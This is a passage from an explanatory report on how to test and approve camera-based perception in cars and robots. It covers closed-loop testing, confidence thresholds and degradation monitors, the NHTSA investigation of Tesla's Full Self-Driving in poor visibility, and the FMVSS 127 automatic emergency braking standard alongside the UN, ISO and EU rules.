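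A network that answers "centred and straight" to every image still satisfies the sequence version, because the modelled aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight, and nothing pushes it off course. A real aircraft would eventually drift in a crosswind. This network fails the check against the safe lists for still images as soon as the test includes an image taken from near the edge. An approver should therefore check which disturbances the vehicle model includes before relying on a proof that uses it.

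### Training on the consequences of errors

If some errors matter more than others, developers can train the network to avoid those first. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to an object detector in a driving simulator. The detector's output controlled a car's speed, and four rules penalised collisions (by the square of the car's speed), driving too close to an obstacle, needless braking and failure to make progress. Training corrected a wrong detection only when it contributed to a violation of these rules.

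They compared this with ordinary training, which rewards correct boxes around all objects, and with a mixture of the two. All training took place in clear weather. "Relevant" objects are those ahead in the car's own lane, and a lower violation score is better:

| Training reward and weather | Violation score | Accuracy on relevant objects | Accuracy on other objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct boxes, clear | 105.6 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
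| Safety scores, clear | 76.5 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Both, clear | 102.3 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Correct boxes, fog | 479.3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Safety scores, fog | 129.4 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Both, fog | 164.0 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

In clear weather, the detector trained on safety scores did worse than the ordinary detector on objects that didn't matter but much better on those that did. Its advantage was larger in fog, which neither detector had seen in training. Fog more than quadrupled the ordinary detector's violation score and raised the safety-trained detector's by about 70 percent.

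Even accuracy on relevant objects doesn't fully predict the violation score. In fog, the detector trained with both rewards was more accurate on both relevant and other objects than the one trained on safety scores alone, but it had more violations. In clear weather, its accuracy on relevant objects was 24 points higher than the ordinary detector's, but it hardly improved the violation score.

These small differences may be noise, as the paper gives one score per case without a measure of spread. The total also adds squared speeds to distances in metres, so the difference between 129 and 164 has no physical unit that an approver could use to judge safety. The large difference in fog is more convincing, because the collision score alone fell from 303.6 to 47.4. But a detector trained this way depends on its controller. If a later version of the car can change lanes, vehicles in the next lane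 become relevant, and this detector has learned to give them less weight.

### Robot arms that succeed without seeing the object

Some newer systems have no separate vision model to score. A vision-language-action policy is a single network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. It doesn't have to output the positions of objects, so testers usually measure whether the arm completes the task.

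Benchmarks from 2026 show that these policies are far from robust. On LIBERO-MOR, success rates fell from 79 to 97 percent in normal conditions to about 40 to 63 percent under perturbation. On IndustrialVLA-Bench, changes in illumination had little effect on the policies, but their success rate averaged only 58 percent when the camera changed.

This matches the results for image models, which lose little when the colour of the light changes and a lot when the viewpoint does. Moving the camera also causes an error specific to the control loop. It shifts every object in the image, so a policy that has learned to reach for a certain place in the picture reaches for the wrong place on the table. The error is similar in every frame, so it doesn't average out as noise would.

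LIBERO-VPro found that policies often succeeded even when the target object was masked in the image, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on task success alone. A policy can do this if it has memorized the arm's movement and the object is always in roughly the same place. Such a policy would look perfectly invariant to lighting but would fail if the object moved.

Like tests on still images, closed-loop tests therefore need cases in which the correct response changes. If the tester moves the cup 20 cm, the arm should follow it. If she removes or masks the cup, the arm should stop or search, and a completed grasping movement should count against the policy.

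### What a pass-or-fail count leaves out

Two successful runs can have very different margins. Work from October 2026 reports that policies that still succeed under perturbation may move more roughly. A robot arm that jerks as it reaches for a cup gets the same score as one that moves smoothly, though the jerking may spill the coffee or wear out the arm's joints. Similarly, a car can avoid a pedestrian with a late emergency stop that throws its passengers forward.

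The TaxiNet tests recorded the margin as well as the result. For the requirement to stay within 1.5 m throughout the run, it is

margin = 1.5 m − largest distance from the centreline during the run

An aircraft that strays by 0.2 m passes with a margin of 1.3 m, and one that strays by 1.4 m passes with a margin of 0.1 m. If darkness reduces the typical margin from 1.3 m to 0.1 m without causing a failure, the success rate stays at 100 percent, but the smaller margin is a clear warning that slightly worse conditions will cause failures.

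A single success rate also hides how performance declines as conditions get worse. The remedy is to measure success at several severities, plot the results as a curve and calculate the area under it. If S(v) is the success rate at severity v, and V is the highest severity tested, the normalised area is

area = (1 / V) × ∫ S(v) dv, from 0 to V

An area of 100 percent means that the system never failed at any severity. With a handful of test points, the tester joins them with straight lines. Here are two invented policies at five levels of darkness:

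| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 95% | 94% | 92% | 60% | 20% | 75.9% |
| Policy B | 95% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 70.6% |

The policies would score equally in a test at severity 3 alone. Policy A does better by area because it maintains its performance much longer, although it then collapses.

The area under the curve is an average, so it can hide a collapse in one condition. It also changes if someone relabels the severity scale or adds a harder level. An approver should first decide which severities the system will encounter. If the robot's workplace never gets darker than severity 2, policy A's lowest success rate is 92 percent and policy B's is 70 percent, and the collapse at severity 4 is irrelevant. If severity 4 can occur, neither policy is acceptable for a task that matters. The area is useful for comparing versions during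 development, but an acceptance threshold should apply to the lowest success rate within the required range of severities.

### When accuracy is an adequate substitute

Running thousands of closed-loop tests after every small change to a network would waste resources. These tests also usually take place in a simulator, whose images may be easier or harder for the network than real ones. Component accuracy is an adequate substitute when testers know which errors lead to task failure and score them separately, for example by checking whether TaxiNet's answers are safe or whether a network recognizes a stop sign while the vehicle still has room to stop. The test images must also include views from the awkward positions that the vehicle reaches after earlier mistakes, and testers need recorded sequences to see whether errors persist from frame to frame.

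Under those conditions, a developer can use component tests to compare versions of a network that work with the same controller. She should still use closed-loop runs to confirm that the test results predict task success, and repeat those runs when the controller, camera or operating conditions change. Replacing the network's output with the true state, as Fremont and colleagues did, takes little extra work and shows whether a failure comes from the vision model.

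Overall accuracy on independently chosen images can't adequately replace a task test, because it doesn't show which errors remain. A policy that goes straight from images to movement has no intermediate answer to score, so the approver has to rely on task success, with the margin recorded in each run and with trials in which the object has moved or disappeared.

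## Whether a system may instead detect that it cannot see

The tests so far have required the vision model to keep working as conditions get worse. A careful driver can't see far in thick fog, but she notices this, slows down and pulls over if she has to. A car that did the same might not need a detector that works in thick fog. In degradation detection, the system recognizes that conditions have impaired its perception, so that it can warn the driver, slow down or hand over control.

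If the standard is task success, a system may detect that it can't see and slow the car instead, because a car that has slowed enough to stop in time has met the requirement. Slowing down doesn't count under strict invariance or the human rule, since both apply only to the model's answers and not to what the car does next. Whether it should count depends on how reliably and how early the system notices that it can't see.

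### Selective prediction

The simplest version lets a model decline to answer. In selective prediction, as *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) defines it, the model's answer comes with a confidence score s, and the system uses the answer only if

s ≥ τ

where τ is a cut-off. Coverage is the share of images on which the system answers, and risk is its average loss on those images, which in the simplest case is its error rate. Raising τ lowers coverage and, if the scores are any good, also lowers risk.

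Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 images wrong, and the developer sets the threshold τ so that the system rejects the 20 lowest-scoring answers. If those include 8 of the 10 errors, coverage is 80 percent and risk is 2/80, or 2.5 percent. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the 20 rejected answers would include only about 2 errors, and risk would stay at about 8/80, or 10 percent. Rejecting answers therefore lowers risk only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

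*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 result in which Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced the error on ImageNet to 2 percent at 60 percent coverage, meaning that the model answered for 60 percent of the images and abstained on the rest. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the model's five best guesses. Abstaining on 40 percent of images is workable when a person can check them by hand, as in sorting holiday photographs, but not in a car, which keeps moving while its vision system abstains.

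A pedestrian detector assigns confidence scores only to the boxes it draws, so when it misses a pedestrian completely, there is no low score to reject. The system therefore needs a separate monitor that checks the image or the state of the camera.

### What a monitor is worth

In this invented example, poor visibility fills 2 percent of driving, the vision model fails in 30 percent of it, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those failures in time. Over 10,000 km, the car drives 200 km in poor visibility. The model fails on 60 km of that, the monitor catches 54 km, and on the last 6 km the car drives on without seeing properly. In general,

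remaining risk = p × f × (1 − d × h)

where p is the share of driving in the condition, f the share of the condition in which the model fails, d the share of failures that the monitor catches in time, and h the share of those in which the handover succeeds. If every handover succeeds, the remaining risk is 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percent of driving.

A model without a monitor that fails only 3 percent of the time in poor visibility has the same remaining risk (0.02 × 0.03) as one with the monitor. By this calculation, adding the monitor lowers risk as much as a tenfold reduction in the model's failures would. By comparison, when Tian and colleagues retrained a steering network on foggy images, its error in fog fell by less than half.

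The result depends heavily on h:

| Handovers that succeed | Remaining risk | Equivalent failure rate with no monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.06% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 5.7% |
| 80% | 0.17% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 0.33% | 16.5% |

If one handover in five goes wrong, the remaining risk nearly triples, although the model and the monitor work exactly as before.

The example also assumes that the failures the monitor misses are no worse than those it catches. They may well be worse, because a monitor that uses the same camera will tend to miss problems that leave most of the image looking normal, such as a patch of glare that hides one lorry. The 2 percent is an average, so the remaining risk is ten times as high for a commuter who spends 20 percent of her driving in fog.

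False alarms don't appear in the formula, but they limit how sensitive a monitor can be. The model works properly on 9,940 of the 10,000 km. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1 percent of that distance, it interrupts about 99 km of normal driving, compared with the 54 km of failures it catches. Nearly two-thirds of the warnings are false, and drivers will probably learn to ignore them. The developer can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but this also lowers d.

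Even 0.06 percent may be too much. If pedestrians are equally common in all conditions, the system would miss 6 in 10,000 of them, and the hypothetical risk budget for pedestrian collisions allowed 1 in 10,000. To stay within that budget, the monitor would have to catch more than 98 percent of the failures, and every handover would have to succeed.

### How well models recognise their own impairment

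Confidence scores tend to become less useful in the conditions where a system needs them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares selective classifiers with an ideal one that rejects its wrong answers before any right ones, using CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions at five severities and the cancer slides from an unfamiliar hospital. As the images diverged further from the training data, the classifiers fell further behind the ideal, and declining to answer no longer reliably separated the easy images from the hard ones.

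*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) gives numbers for a related method, in which the model names a set of possible classes instead of one. The method aims for sets that contain the right class 90 percent of the time, and an uncertain model should name more classes. These are the shares of sets that did contain the right class, averaged over Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and motion blur:

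| Model family | Mildest corruption | Most severe corruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 90.5% | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| SigLIP | 88.5% | 70.0% |

Under the strongest noise, SigLIP's figure fell to 53 percent. The sets grew in response, to an average of between 146 and 271 classes depending on the model, but not enough to maintain 90 percent. A monitor could still use the size of the sets as an alarm, but the 90 percent target is unreliable once the images have deteriorated.

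Another approach is to limit the share of missed objects and measure how many false alarms result. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes an existing camera detector and lowers its confidence cut-off until it misses no more than 20 percent of the objects. A single cut-off for all weather failed to meet this limit in fog. Separate cut-offs for each kind of weather met it in every case, and separate cut-offs also worked for night images. But the detector produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image, depending on the condition. A car can't drive if it brakes for 117 nonexistent objects per image, so in the worst conditions adjusting the cut-off isn't enough to make the detector usable. Choosing the right cut-off also requires the car to identify the weather, which is itself a form of degradation detection.

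A monitor can instead check the camera's images for degradation. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes one that runs alongside a car's driver-assistance software and gives each image a health score. Its developers trained it to recognise twelve kinds of degradation, without telling it when any particular detector fails, so in principle it works with other detectors. The score fell steadily as each kind of degradation worsened. They also measured the monitor's lead, which is positive if it warns before the detector fails. An approver needs to know that lead in seconds on a real road, because fog may thicken over several minutes while a low sun can blind a camera the moment a car comes over a hill.

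### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows what can happen when degradation detection doesn't work as intended. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and intervene when necessary. It relies entirely on cameras to see the road.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On 18 March 2026 the agency raised the evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*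 (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The agency is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

In the 2024 document, the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. The 2026 document made this more specific, describing a failure of the degradation detection system to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under the 2026 wording, a camera that can't see through dust would not be defective if the system recognised the problem and warned the driver in time.

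In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. The agency found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detector and the monitor had failed together, as in the last 6 km of the example.

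These crashes don't show how often the monitor fails. When a warning works, there is no crash to report, and nobody has published how far these cars drive in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility, so even a full answer wouldn't be enough to calculate p. NHTSA also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

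### Tesla's account

Tesla used both cameras and radar until mid-2021, when it began to switch to cameras alone and introduced degradation detection through a software update. It started work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported to NHTSA a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improved version may have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the improved version or which cars had it.

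Tesla has also said publicly that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare, according to the document that closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Using the sensor's raw counts could plausibly preserve faint differences that ordinary image processing discards. But raw counts can't remove the shot noise that glare adds or recover detail from saturated pixels, so the claim that the capability eliminates the degradation needs strong evidence. Raw counts also can't reveal a car that is completely hidden by dust.

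A second kind of sensor could help with detection and give the monitor a check on the camera. If radar detects a large object ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued for cameras mainly on cost in Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He estimated that a Tesla costs perhaps a quarter as much as a car from its competitor Waymo, which uses more expensive sensors. Cheaper cars can reach more people, but that doesn't answer the objection that a camera is poor at detecting when it cannot see.

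### The distances and times that NHTSA requested

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a 24-part request for information. Much of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) reads like a list of the figures needed to set an acceptance threshold:

| Figure requested | What an approver could work out from it |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum detection and classification distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | The highest speed at which the car can still stop in time |
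| Time from when the obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it | How far the car travels before it can respond |
| Times from recognition to alert, and from alert to disengagement | How long the driver has to take over |
| The monitor's correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and its cut-off | The monitor's catch rate d, and the cost in false alarms |
| Studies of how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene | Part of the handover success rate h |

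The agency also asked how the figures change with severity, such as the density of the fog, and which conditions the system can't recognise at all.

In its letter, the agency asks for a maximum detection distance but doesn't specify how often detection has to succeed at that distance. If Tesla reported the distance at which the system succeeds half the time, as in the Johnson criteria, the figure couldn't be used to decide how fast the car may drive. The agency needs the detection rate at each distance and the number of independent trials used to measure it.

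Several of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between warnings and false alarms. The agency asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and about any resulting rise in missed detections. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, false alerts are less annoying, but a driver who is looking away is more likely to miss a real one.

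NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the questions, including the one on false detections, to 23 September. The distances and times were still due on 12 August. Tesla's answers don't appear to be public, and there is no sign yet of a recall or a decision to close the case. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which here means by September 2027, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

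### Whether the driver takes over

A handover works only if the driver is paying attention and knows she may have to take over. In its first information request, NHTSA noted that drivers may not realise they are responsible for judging whether conditions fall within the operational design domain. In the July letter, the agency quotes Tesla's public claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether it is accurate. A driver who believes that claim has less reason to watch the road when snow starts to fall.

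Some drivers may not be watching at all. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* describes a letter in which a member of Congress cites 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Tesla says that its systems require "fully attentive" drivers. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked police car in California, and the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators have not confirmed that the system was on. These reports rule out simply assuming that h is 1, though they don't give a value for it.

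Tesla's changes could raise or lower h. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the new version can monitor drivers' attention more often when they wear hats or sunglasses, but monitors it less strictly in the higher-speed driving profiles. At higher speeds, a car travels farther during any delay in the driver's response.

Even if a system detects that it cannot see and warns an attentive driver, the driver may not have time to stop. Suppose a car at 100 km/h enters a cloud of dust, and a stopped lorry is 150 m further on. The system takes 1 second to detect the dust and half a second to issue an alert, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand and brake (all invented values). The car travels 111 m in those 4 seconds. On dry asphalt, with the friction value from the NIST study, it needs another 53 m to stop, so it hits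 the lorry at about 52 km/h.

If the car starts to brake by itself as soon as it recognises the dust, it stops after 81 m, with 69 m to spare. An approver should therefore give more credit to a system that slows the car while alerting the driver than to one that only alerts the driver. But the approver should also count needless slowdowns, because a car that brakes hard for every patch of glare risks being hit from behind, and one that stops completely in fog becomes an obstacle that the next driver may not see.

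## What safety rules require and what a passed test shows

A regulator's robustness threshold has to be more definite than a researcher's, because engineers must be able to apply it on a test track and carmakers can challenge it in court. The United States' rule for automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when a crash is imminent, specifies light levels in lux and speeds in km/h. The United Nations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European Union mostly let manufacturers set the numbers.

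### The US braking standard

NHTSA, the U.S. road safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a car to warn the driver and brake "such that the subject vehicle does not collide with the pedestrian test mannequin".

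This threshold is based on task success, so the detector may lose the mannequin in half the frames or mistake it for a cyclist, as long as the car stops in time. In a reply to carmakers, NHTSA (2024) confirmed that the standard doesn't specify when a car brakes or how hard.

The system has to work for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, and for vehicles ahead at up to 145 km/h. The track tests for vehicles stop well short of that. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the car must avoid it unaided from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h, and from up to 100 km/h when a robot also presses the brake pedal. These tests take place only in daylight, while the pedestrian tests also include darkness. The test conditions are:

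| Condition | Required for the tests |
| --- | --- |
| Daylight | 2,000 lux or more |
| Darkness | 0.2 lux or less before the car's own lights, with low beams and separately with high beams |
| Low sun | No driving towards or away from a sun less than 15 degrees high and within 25 degrees of the car's line of travel |
| Weather | 0 to 40 °C, with no rain, snow, fog or smoke |
| Road | Dry, with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02 |
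| Surroundings | Nothing within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path, unless the test calls for it |
| Sensors | Clean and unobstructed |

The two light levels differ by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 stops, and the standard has no test in between. Kotseruba and Tsotsos recreated an overcast day (1,000 lux) and twilight (10 lux), which both fall in this gap. The standard also leaves out sun glare, fog and dust, the conditions in the Tesla crashes.

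The test result also depends on the road being dry. A car travelling at 60 km/h can stop on a dry road in about 14 m once the brakes are fully on. Suppose it passes the test with 1 m to spare. On a wet road, braking at the 7 m/s² that Mori and colleagues cite for emergency stops, the same car would hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h, even if its detector worked just as well in the rain.

The standard requires the system to check continuously for malfunctions, including those "caused solely by sensor obstructions", and to show the driver a warning light if it can no longer meet the requirements. Mud on the lens clearly counts as an obstruction, but fog in front of a clean lens probably doesn't.

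It also includes tests in which the car should not brake hard. Without them, a system could pass by braking for everything. In one such test, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and any automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration to what the driver's own braking would produce.

### Why NHTSA permits no contact

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* gives the reasons for the rule. Traffic crashes killed 6,272 pedestrians in the US in 2019, up from 4,302 in 2010, and 77 percent of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. Twenty carmakers had already volunteered to fit emergency braking, but their commitment covered only low speeds, and most deaths occur above 40 km/h. NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year.

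Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to permit contact at up to 10 km/h. The agency refused. It estimated that the change would result in 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, 3 more serious injuries and 1 more death each year in collisions with pedestrians. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9 percent of the standard's benefits for pedestrians.

Engineers can check these figures, as anyone who derives thresholds from consequences would want. By these figures, the carmakers' version would keep about 95 percent of the estimated benefit for pedestrians. The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether the stricter one causes more needless braking, and how much harm that braking does.

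Nobody has measured whether NHTSA's automatic emergency braking rule will make cars brake needlessly more often. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, argued that it will because cars will have to react earlier, and that this will cause rear-end collisions. In its simulations of one test, where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car had only 0.35 seconds to respond. NHTSA called the argument speculative because the carmakers offered no data on how often needless braking would occur. But the agency had no data either, and its analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same.

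That assumption is hard to accept for a system that meets the standard by lowering its detector's confidence cut-off, since lower cut-offs normally produce more false alarms. A better detector could reduce both false alarms and missed detections. NHTSA says the standard's total benefits are 17 to 21 times its costs, so some extra rear-end crashes wouldn't make it a bad rule. That is a good argument for having a standard, but the case for zero contact over 10 km/h depends on a much smaller sum.

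### What the cars could do, and the deadline

The other main objection was that cars can't meet the standard. In NHTSA's 2023 research, one car avoided contact in every pedestrian test and in all but three of the tests with a vehicle ahead. In those three, it hit the vehicle at about 5 km/h or less. The car cost less than the average new car, and its makers had not designed it for this standard. The Alliance replied that cars had failed more than a quarter of the pedestrian runs even at 16 km/h, and that no car passed every run at 65 km/h in the dark.

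Both sides can be right. US law allows NHTSA to set standards that force carmakers to improve. One car's success shows that the technology exists, but not that every carmaker can fit it to every model by a given date.

On 17 January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. The government soon asked for a pause so that it could review the standard, and the court agreed in February, according to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The case was still pending in November 2026, when Reuters reported on it in *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, published by Boursorama.

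Most carmakers still have until 1 September 2029 to meet the automatic emergency braking rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031. The announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the proposal is open to public comment and has no force until the agency adopts it. The agency says that the technology hasn't progressed as much as expected, and that in preliminary tests 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. According to the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles without the delay, and so be barred from selling them. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

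The proposal would keep the ban on contact, but NHTSA is asking for evidence on whether the ban is practicable and how much needless braking it causes. The proposal would also add a procedure to check that a car detects its own malfunctions, which carmakers requested in 2024 and NHTSA refused.

### Five out of seven, or every time

FMVSS 127 requires a car to pass every test run, and NHTSA can make as many runs as it likes. Carmakers asked NHTSA to let a car pass if it avoids contact in five of seven runs. NHTSA refused because other braking standards allow several attempts to compensate for differences between human test drivers, and no human driver operates the brakes in these tests.

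The choice makes a large difference. If runs are independent, these are a car's chances of passing:

| True success rate per run | One run | Five of seven | Seven of seven | 100 of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 99.3% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99% | almost 100% | 93.2% | 36.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.4% | 47.8% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 85.2% | 21.0% | almost 0% |

Under the carmakers' rule, a car that hits the mannequin once in every ten runs would nearly always pass. But their complaint about unlimited runs has some basis, because a car that fails once in a thousand runs has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a hundred. No physical system can guarantee no contact over unlimited runs, so a carmaker has to guess how many runs the agency will make.

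An approver has to ask the reverse question, which is how bad a car could still be after it passes. If it completes n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five clean runs, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.549, or 45 percent. A car that fails 45 percent of the time would still pass five runs in a row one time in twenty. Seven clean runs lower the limit to 35 percent, and 20 lower it to 14 percent. Getting below 1 percent takes 299 clean runs, the same number as for the pedestrian detector with a required recall of 99 percent. For a car that passes exactly five runs out of seven, the limit is 66 percent.

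A failed run is much more informative than a passed one. A single collision under valid test conditions proves that the car doesn't meet the standard, and NHTSA needs 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of catching a car that fails one run in ten. This suits the American system, in which carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator looks for violations. Carmakers need enough evidence of their own to be confident that their vehicles comply, and the standard lets them decide how much is enough.

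The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent samples of the conditions that matter. NHTSA told the carmakers that repeated runs wouldn't solve their problem with variability, because the track, the aim of the headlamps and the mannequin hardly vary between runs in the same place. For the same reason, 299 runs with one mannequin show mainly that the car reliably stops for that mannequin, and are weak evidence about people who look different.

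### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Pedestrian braking systems reduce collisions with pedestrians by 27 percent overall but make a negligible difference in the dark, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers (Smith, 2025, *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS*). Carmakers designed these systems before any US standard required them to work at night, so this result doesn't show what FMVSS 127 will achieve.

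IIHS also drove three 2023 models towards mannequins at night at 25 mph. The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 hit most of them. Both cars slowed for a mannequin in black clothes but drove into mannequins with reflective strips. The Subaru Forester had only one collision, also with a mannequin in reflective clothing. The Mazda slowed much more when the testers added 10 lux of light, but did much worse at 20 lux. A tester who checked only full darkness and daylight would have missed this.

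The German motoring club ADAC found a similar problem in six newer cars, as Fakti.bg's *ADAC* reports. For each car, the testers found a speed at which it could still avoid a mannequin in ordinary dark clothes, then changed only the clothes. Every car stopped for an adult in a simple warning vest, but almost all failed to stop for one in standard reflective workwear. All six recognised a child in dark clothes, but only the Mercedes CLA avoided a child in reflective clothing with a school bag. If these speeds were close to each system's limit, a slight delay in recognition would have been enough to cause a collision, so the cars might do better at lower speeds.

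ADAC's method is a practical test of invariance because it compares each car with itself while one nuisance variable changes. ADAC found a weakness that a pass with one mannequin would not have revealed. Reflective strips on moving arms and legs help drivers recognise a person, so they should not make that person harder for a car to detect.

### The UN rules and the careful driver

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two rules on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. There are two because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements. Both require automated driving to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

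This requirement sets a human standard for driving, not for recognizing images. People in the experiments by Hu and colleagues saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, whereas a competent and careful driver looks at the road for as long as she needs, slows down when she can't see, and doesn't text. She is also better than the average driver, so a carmaker can't meet the requirement by matching the accident statistics of all drivers, including drunk and tired ones.

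Comparing an automated driving system with a human driver requires numbers for the human's performance. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, models a driver's response to events such as a car cutting in ahead. The modeled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 48 km/h, the driver's car travels about 15 m before braking starts. The model covers the driver's reactions once the other car has started to cut in, but not how well the driver sees that car at dusk, so an approver can't use it to derive a detection rate for low light.

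The new rules rely mainly on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The evidence can include simulations, track tests, road tests and records from vehicles in service. One reason is that direct proof would take too long. A carmaker would need to drive about 300 million km without a pedestrian collision to show with 95 percent confidence that its car causes fewer than one per 100 million km, the figure from the invented risk budget. A software update could then invalidate much of that evidence.

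A safety case can cover fog, glare and wet roads, which the FMVSS 127 tests leave out. But the quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and assess it, and without a fixed test, two assessors could accept different miss rates for the same detector.

Much also depends on how the manufacturer defines the operational design domain. J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, allows the domain to include limits on environment, place and time of day. ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for describing it, covering the road and its surroundings, conditions such as weather and light, and moving objects such as other traffic. Neither standard specifies which conditions a system must handle. A manufacturer could exclude unlit roads from its automated driving system's domain, provided that the system recognises such a road and responds safely. NHTSA chose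 the conditions in FMVSS 127, so manufacturers can't exclude darkness from them.

### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and Article 15

ISO 21448 covers harm caused by a car that works as its designers intended, for example because its camera can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The goal is that neither such limitations nor foreseeable misuse creates unreasonable risk. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them, then try to reduce the risk from known hazards and find unknown ones.

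The standard asks developers to define an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a certain kind of failure. It doesn't set a universal miss rate or distance. Czarnecki and Salay take the same approach.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this to parts of a car that use machine learning. Developers derive the model's safety requirements from the vehicle's, choose data that represents the conditions of use, and use test results to argue that the model meets its requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 has no universal accuracy figure either.

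Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, in areas well beyond transport. They must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Of all these rules, the second phrase comes closest to requiring as much invariance as possible. But the "appropriate" level depends on the system's purpose, and may be lower than the maximum possible. Providers must declare the accuracy level and how they measured it, but the Act doesn't set a minimum. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules, but the Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes new ones.

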